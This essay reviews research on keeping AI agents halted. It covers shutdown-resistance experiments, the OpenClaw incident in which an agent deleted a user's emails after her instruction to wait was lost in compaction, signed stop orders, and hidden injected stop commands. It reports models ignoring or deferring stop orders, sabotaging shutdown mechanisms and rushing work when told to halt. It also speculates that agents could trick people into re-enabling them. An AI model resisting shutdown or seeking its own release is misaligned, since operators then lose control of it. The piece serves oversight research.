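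Conitzer gives an example of how hard it is to block every way an agent could influence its release. Suppose an AI answers scientific questions inside a sealed sandbox, and people read its work only after switching it off. The AI can't influence anyone while it runs, but it might design the work to trick readers into turning it back on, this time outside the sandbox. An inspector who reads anything a halted agent has written could be tricked in the same way.

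Rules that ignore the agent's conduct also discard information. Suppose 20% of halted robots are still faulty when their cases come up. If the principal releases robots at random, about 20% of those released will be faulty. If the principal instead reads their records and releases 90% of the sound robots and 10% of the faulty ones, only about 3% of those released will be faulty. If the faulty robots learn to doctor their records so well that half of these robots are released, the figure rises to about 12%, which is still better than releasing robots at random. The records become useless only when faulty robots are released as often as sound ones.

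A principal should therefore not ignore the agent's records merely because the agent could influence them. However, this calculation covers only which robots get released, and leaves out the harm that robots may do while doctoring their records and the risk that an inspector who trusts the records will stop looking for other evidence. Using records from equipment that the agent cannot alter avoids some of these problems, because the agent can then affect what the records show mainly by working well.

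Fixed terms also remove the agent's influence over its release. A robot that will be halted for a month whatever it does gains nothing by behaving well during that month. If its owners want to reward good behaviour, they have to let it affect the robot's release and check that it is genuine.

### Who is supposed to end the halt

Each remedy depends on an assumption about who lifts the halt. The original compensation formula assumes nobody does. With a matching penalty, anyone may lift the halt at any time, provided the program detects the release and applies the penalty. If somebody starts a copy of the agent without the penalty, that copy keeps the full gain from release.

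Thornley's principle treats a stop as the end of the agent's life, so it doesn't cover release until the designers decide how to count halted time. Shutdown-seeking suits only a halt that nobody ends, unless the goal covers just the first shutdown after each start. Perez points out that Conitzer's guarantee needs developers who, after such a shutdown, "will in fact immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point". Developers would need the same restraint to leave the halted system off.

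A path-specific objective requires the designers to know who will decide on the agent's release, because they have to mark that person's judgement in their model. If a second operator can also release the agent and the designers leave her out of the model, the agent has as much reason to lobby her as before. An independent inspector avoids this only if nobody else can overrule the inspection. With a fixed term or a random draw, no person ends the halt, so it is no longer a standing halt. The agent then resumes work on the appointed day even if the fault remains.

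## What language-model agents do when they are told to stop

A language-model agent combines a language model, which only writes text, with a program that acts on that text. The program sends the model a request, runs the commands in the reply, sends back the results and repeats this until the work is done. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) calls this program the harness.

Results about learning agents apply only partly to language-model agents. Q-learning updates its table after every step, so an interruption could in principle change what the agent does next time. Companies usually deploy a language model with fixed weights, which makes it similar to the robot with a frozen policy. If a user halts it on Monday, the same model starts work on Tuesday, with no record of the halt unless someone has left a note in its input.

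If developers later train the model on logs of stopped sessions, they again have to decide how to record halted time. If a stopped session earns no credit because the task is unfinished, training could teach the model to avoid stops, much as a learner avoids them when it treats every time limit as final.

The argument about seeking release applies even to a model that doesn't learn from halts. It can read that somebody has stopped it, work out that its task is unfinished, and write to the person in charge to ask for release. Most experiments, however, measure only what a model does when the stop arrives.

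### Where the stop is kept

A stop can be text the model reads, a setting in the harness, or a loss of access to things the agent needs. Each can end without the principal deciding to end it.

| Where the stop is kept | Example | What can end it without the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the model's context | An instruction to delete nothing until the user agrees | The harness shortens the conversation and loses the instruction |
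| A setting in the harness | A stop button that ends the current run | A scheduled job, another agent's message or an automatic restart begins a new run |
| Withdrawn access | A cancelled password | The agent has a second password, or a routine renews the first |

The context is all the text that the model receives with a request, and its length is limited. When a conversation approaches the limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work through many such summaries, uses an instruction that describes the task as paused and asks for a summary for another agent that "will resume the original task". The instruction asks for constraints, but it assumes throughout that work will continue. The harness keeps the original task and the latest action word for word, so a user's order to wait, given halfway through,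 would remain in the context only if the summary included it.

A setting in the harness doesn't depend on what the model remembers, but a harness can start work in several ways. According to Joshi, users, schedules and other agents can all start a run, so a stop button that covers only the current run would not prevent a scheduled run from starting later. Joshi's checklist requires that after a stop the harness starts no new tool and sends the model no new request. Joshi's own harness passed its tests of that rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping, though this is one product assessed by its builder.

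Some software restarts the model on purpose. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which software kept a coding agent running for tens of hours by prompting it to continue whenever it ended its turn and starting a fresh session every hour. This suited the experiment, but if someone had told the model to stop and it had obeyed, the software would still have prompted it to continue.

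Messages from other agents are harder to foresee. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recounts an investigation of security tests at OpenAI in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Nobody had halted these agents, but a halted agent with access to such a board could read another agent's instruction to resume.

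Withdrawing access works whatever the model writes because, as Perez points out, a model's resistance has no effect until the program carries it out. A harness that executes nothing, or an account that no longer works, can therefore maintain a halt that the model would ignore. But neither necessarily stops what is already under way. Joshi warns that a command can keep running after the harness has discarded the reply that started it.

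### An inbox and an instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of an agent built with OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison quotes her explanation on his weblog that the inbox's size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

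The agent began deleting emails, and Yue's screenshots show that she sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling it not to, while it went on issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and Goldman (2026) quotes her in *Fortune* saying she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all its processes.

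Nearly everything known about the case comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents it as her report. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's apology mentions hundreds of emails trashed or archived. The agent also wrote that it remembered the instruction, but this is weak evidence against Yue's explanation because she had just repeated the instruction in her question.

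Compaction may explain why the agent started, but not why three new messages failed to stop it. They may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have read them and carried on. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* relays readers' claim that OpenClaw itself recognises a plain "stop" as a command. If they are right, the harness may have passed Yue's longer messages to the model as ordinary text.

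Yue's first instruction was a standing halt on one kind of action, given only as a sentence in the conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in an experiment. They told an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. The harness compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on, without authorising any deletion.

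In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (about 37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary included the instruction.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions, but only to 13. In the example Wang and colleagues print, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. A reminder restores the halt in such a case but conflicts with the agent's description of the task.

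Wang and colleagues then tested fifteen instructions of various kinds in long conversations. The summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In one set of conversations, retention reached about 90% for most compactors at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew. A halt kept as text is therefore most likely to be lost in long-running work, where people are also least likely to be watching.

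Their remedy is to extract such instructions, store them apart from the summary and add them back after every compaction. This preserved more than 90% of them. The stored text resembles a latch's halt variable, except that the model must still choose to follow it. Yue's agent did something similar when it wrote her rule into a memory file, which survives compaction. The agent can probably also edit that file, so the rule serves as a reminder but does not bind the agent.

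### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents obey a halt that arrives mid-task. Each agent was checking the health of a server by running a few harmless commands. After the first or second command, a notice told it to stop issuing commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The proposed standard behind the notice expressly rules out unfinished work as a reason to continue.

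Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini stopped in any of 40 trials. When the notice to stop came at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the check, running about 2.5 more commands on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same server with the notice in the command output.

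These models are fairly old, but results were similar for newer ones on a second task. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped on their own in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28, and the other five models stopped in only 8% of their trials.

Munirathinam then had the harness look for the notice in every result and end the run as soon as it appeared. This worked in all 120 trials, with no false alarms in 60 control runs. Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn.

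A model can have a good reason to ignore a stop notice in a command's output, so not every failure shows stubbornness. The output can contain text from anyone, and ignoring orders hidden in it protects the model against attackers. This reason doesn't apply to the trials in which the notice arrived as a message and the model acknowledged it.

The standard has directives for refusing entry, slowing down, warning and halting, but none that lifts a halt. Once the harness has ended the run, the agent works again only if someone or something starts a new one.

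### A pause or the end

If agents try to avoid halts because of the work they will miss, they should resist a stop they expect to be permanent more than a short one. The best-known shutdown experiments provide some evidence on this.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). Each model worked through simple maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of trials.

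Instructions greatly changed how often the models interfered with shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues found that instructions worked less well in the system prompt, where developers put general directions to a model. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

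In an earlier round of the work, published in July 2025, the researchers also told some models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Every model they tested then resisted substantially more often, as one would expect if an agent loses more from a halt when it is less likely to be released. The researchers treated the result with caution because the statement was unrealistic and the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

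A reader reran the experiment with a new prompt telling the models that, once a shutdown was announced, they would earn points for shutting down and none for the maths. Models avoided shutdown in 1 of 400 runs. With a similar line about never running again, they avoided it in 4 of 400, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reader concluded that the models were trying to complete a task and had no general drive to survive. This evidence is weaker because the reader had refined the prompt on two of the models tested.

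Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar view in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, where they put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a version of the same environment. They counted it as complying only if it went ahead with the shutdown immediately. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes with no advance instruction and in 84% when told beforehand to allow a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority and how to carry it out. It still did so when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under either version of these instructions.

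The DeepMind researchers also moved the shutdown to after the models had submitted their answers, and all three models always complied. The researchers attribute the original behaviour to ambiguous instructions, but they don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

A critic in the discussion of the post objected that ambiguous instructions didn't explain the results. On this view, the models had correctly reasoned that being shut down would keep them from finishing, and clearer instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction for every situation in which such reasoning might arise. One of the researchers answered that the aim of finishing the current task explains the results without assuming a general tendency towards self-preservation.

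The two reruns have a more basic limitation for standing halts, because both tested the effect of a final stop under instructions that had already brought resistance almost to zero. The prospect of never running again might affect resistance only when instructions are vaguer, which would fit both the first result and the later ones. The experiments do show that clear instructions had a much larger effect than that prospect.

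Thorstad also advises against reading much into the original finding. It comes from one harmless task, and he attributes the problem largely to Grok 4. He treats the statement about being wiped and replaced as giving the models a reason for the shutdown, whereas the DeepMind researchers meant it to raise the stakes. The models in their experiment always complied even without the statement, so the experiment can't show which effect it had.

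### Signed orders to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test models on recordings of agents at work rather than on a single artificial task. They cut a recording at some point, insert an order to stop and ask a model to respond. The recordings come from two sets of programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They use fifty recordings from each of the three sources, six wordings of the order, ten positions for it and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

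When ordered to stop, the model may stop, defer, reject the order or ask for the order's signature to be checked. The check confirms that the order came from a named trusted operator and belongs to the current task. A response counts as non-compliant if the model defers, rejects the order or keeps working.

Non-compliance was rare overall, at 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% in the SWE-chat sessions and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Rates varied considerably between models, and the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Being tested may have affected the rates. Two other models, acting as judges, easily recognised the benchmark transcripts as evaluations but rated the SWE-chat transcripts about the same as real use.

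On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed the order to stop. The most common stated reason in these cases was that the task took priority.

Some replies fall between obeying and refusing. In about 18% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies with an annotated reason, the agent accepted the order without asking for more time but chose the command for deferring it. The agent may have chosen that command by mistake, in which case the true rate of resistance is below 1.4%. In other replies, the agent deferred the halt to finish or submit work, which lets it decide when its own halt begins.

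A few models treated the stop as a deadline. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This happened in about 4% of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% elsewhere. If an operator is halting an agent because its work is doing damage, speeding up is worse than ignoring the order.

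Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without a trusted operator or signatures. In some of these runs, they hid an order to stop in files and query results that the agent read while working. The correct response was to ignore the order.

| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2, with signatures | The same, without signatures | Hidden orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
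| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, models that nearly always obeyed genuine orders also tended to obey hidden ones. Fable 5 ignored almost every hidden order, but it also failed to stop for nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. A model that can't check where an order comes from has to either obey some hidden orders or ignore some genuine ones.

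Clearer instructions about how to stop, as well as signatures, may explain part of the improvement in the first column, as they did in the DeepMind experiment. Under the same protocol, the models also learned that a trusted operator existed and received a specific command for stopping. In the runs without the protocol, the models carried on with the task in 77% of the non-compliant responses.

### Forged orders to resume

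Biyani and colleagues didn't test orders that lift a halt, but their results suggest that a model that obeys unsigned orders to stop may also obey an unsigned order to resume. For example, a halted agent that can still read its incoming email might restart because a message claims that the operator has approved it. If so, the models that hidden text stops most easily would also be the easiest to restart. This is an inference, and a model might well be more careful about resuming than about stopping.

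Resuming by mistake is usually more harmful than stopping by mistake, as with a padlocked machine. An agent should therefore stop on weak evidence that it has been told to, but resume only on strong evidence that the halt has been lifted. If it required the same strength of evidence for both, it would be too hard to stop or too easy to restart.

In *ShutdownMod*, the signature covers the text of the order, the task and the time of issue. Signatures would help with releases if each signed release also identified the halt it lifts. Otherwise, somebody could reuse last month's genuine release to end today's halt.

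The harness should also act on the result of the check directly, whereas in *ShutdownMod* the model makes the final decision.

### Obeying a stop and staying stopped

Biyani and colleagues note that a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that the shutdown will last. In most of their tests the trial ends with that reply, so a model that agreed to stop and then resumed when the next automatic message arrived would still count as compliant. They point out that a model that had persuaded its operator never to order a stop would also count as compliant.

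The other experiments also end too early. Schlatter and colleagues measured whether a model prevented a shutdown it knew was coming. Munirathinam counted commands after a halt notice, within one short run. The grading scheme in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts attempts to "avoid, delay, or reverse" a shutdown, but it applies to what models write when someone announces or discusses a shutdown, before anybody has halted them.

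The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an agent stays stopped. Only the user could lift the instruction to wait, and the scripted message to continue was vague enough for an agent to mistake it for permission. But the agent kept working on the inbox throughout, so the experiment tests a halt on one kind of action rather than a halt of the whole agent.

Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation checks that an agent it has told to stop has lost its access and is doing nothing. It also recommends including agents that work as a team. Repeating the check after the next compaction, scheduled job and restart would make the drill a test of a standing halt.

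None of these studies records whether a halted agent that can still reach its principal tries to get released. An experiment could stop an agent mid-job but let it write to a log that the principal reads. The experimenter would tell the agent in some runs to expect a restart within the hour, in others that the principal will decide after reading the log, and in others that the halt is final. If the agent is trying to get released, it should argue for a restart most often in the runs where the decision is still open.

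The experiment should also vary whether the agent has unfinished work. In *ShutdownMod*, non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when the order stated that the task had been cancelled. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task should have no reason to seek release once the task is cancelled.
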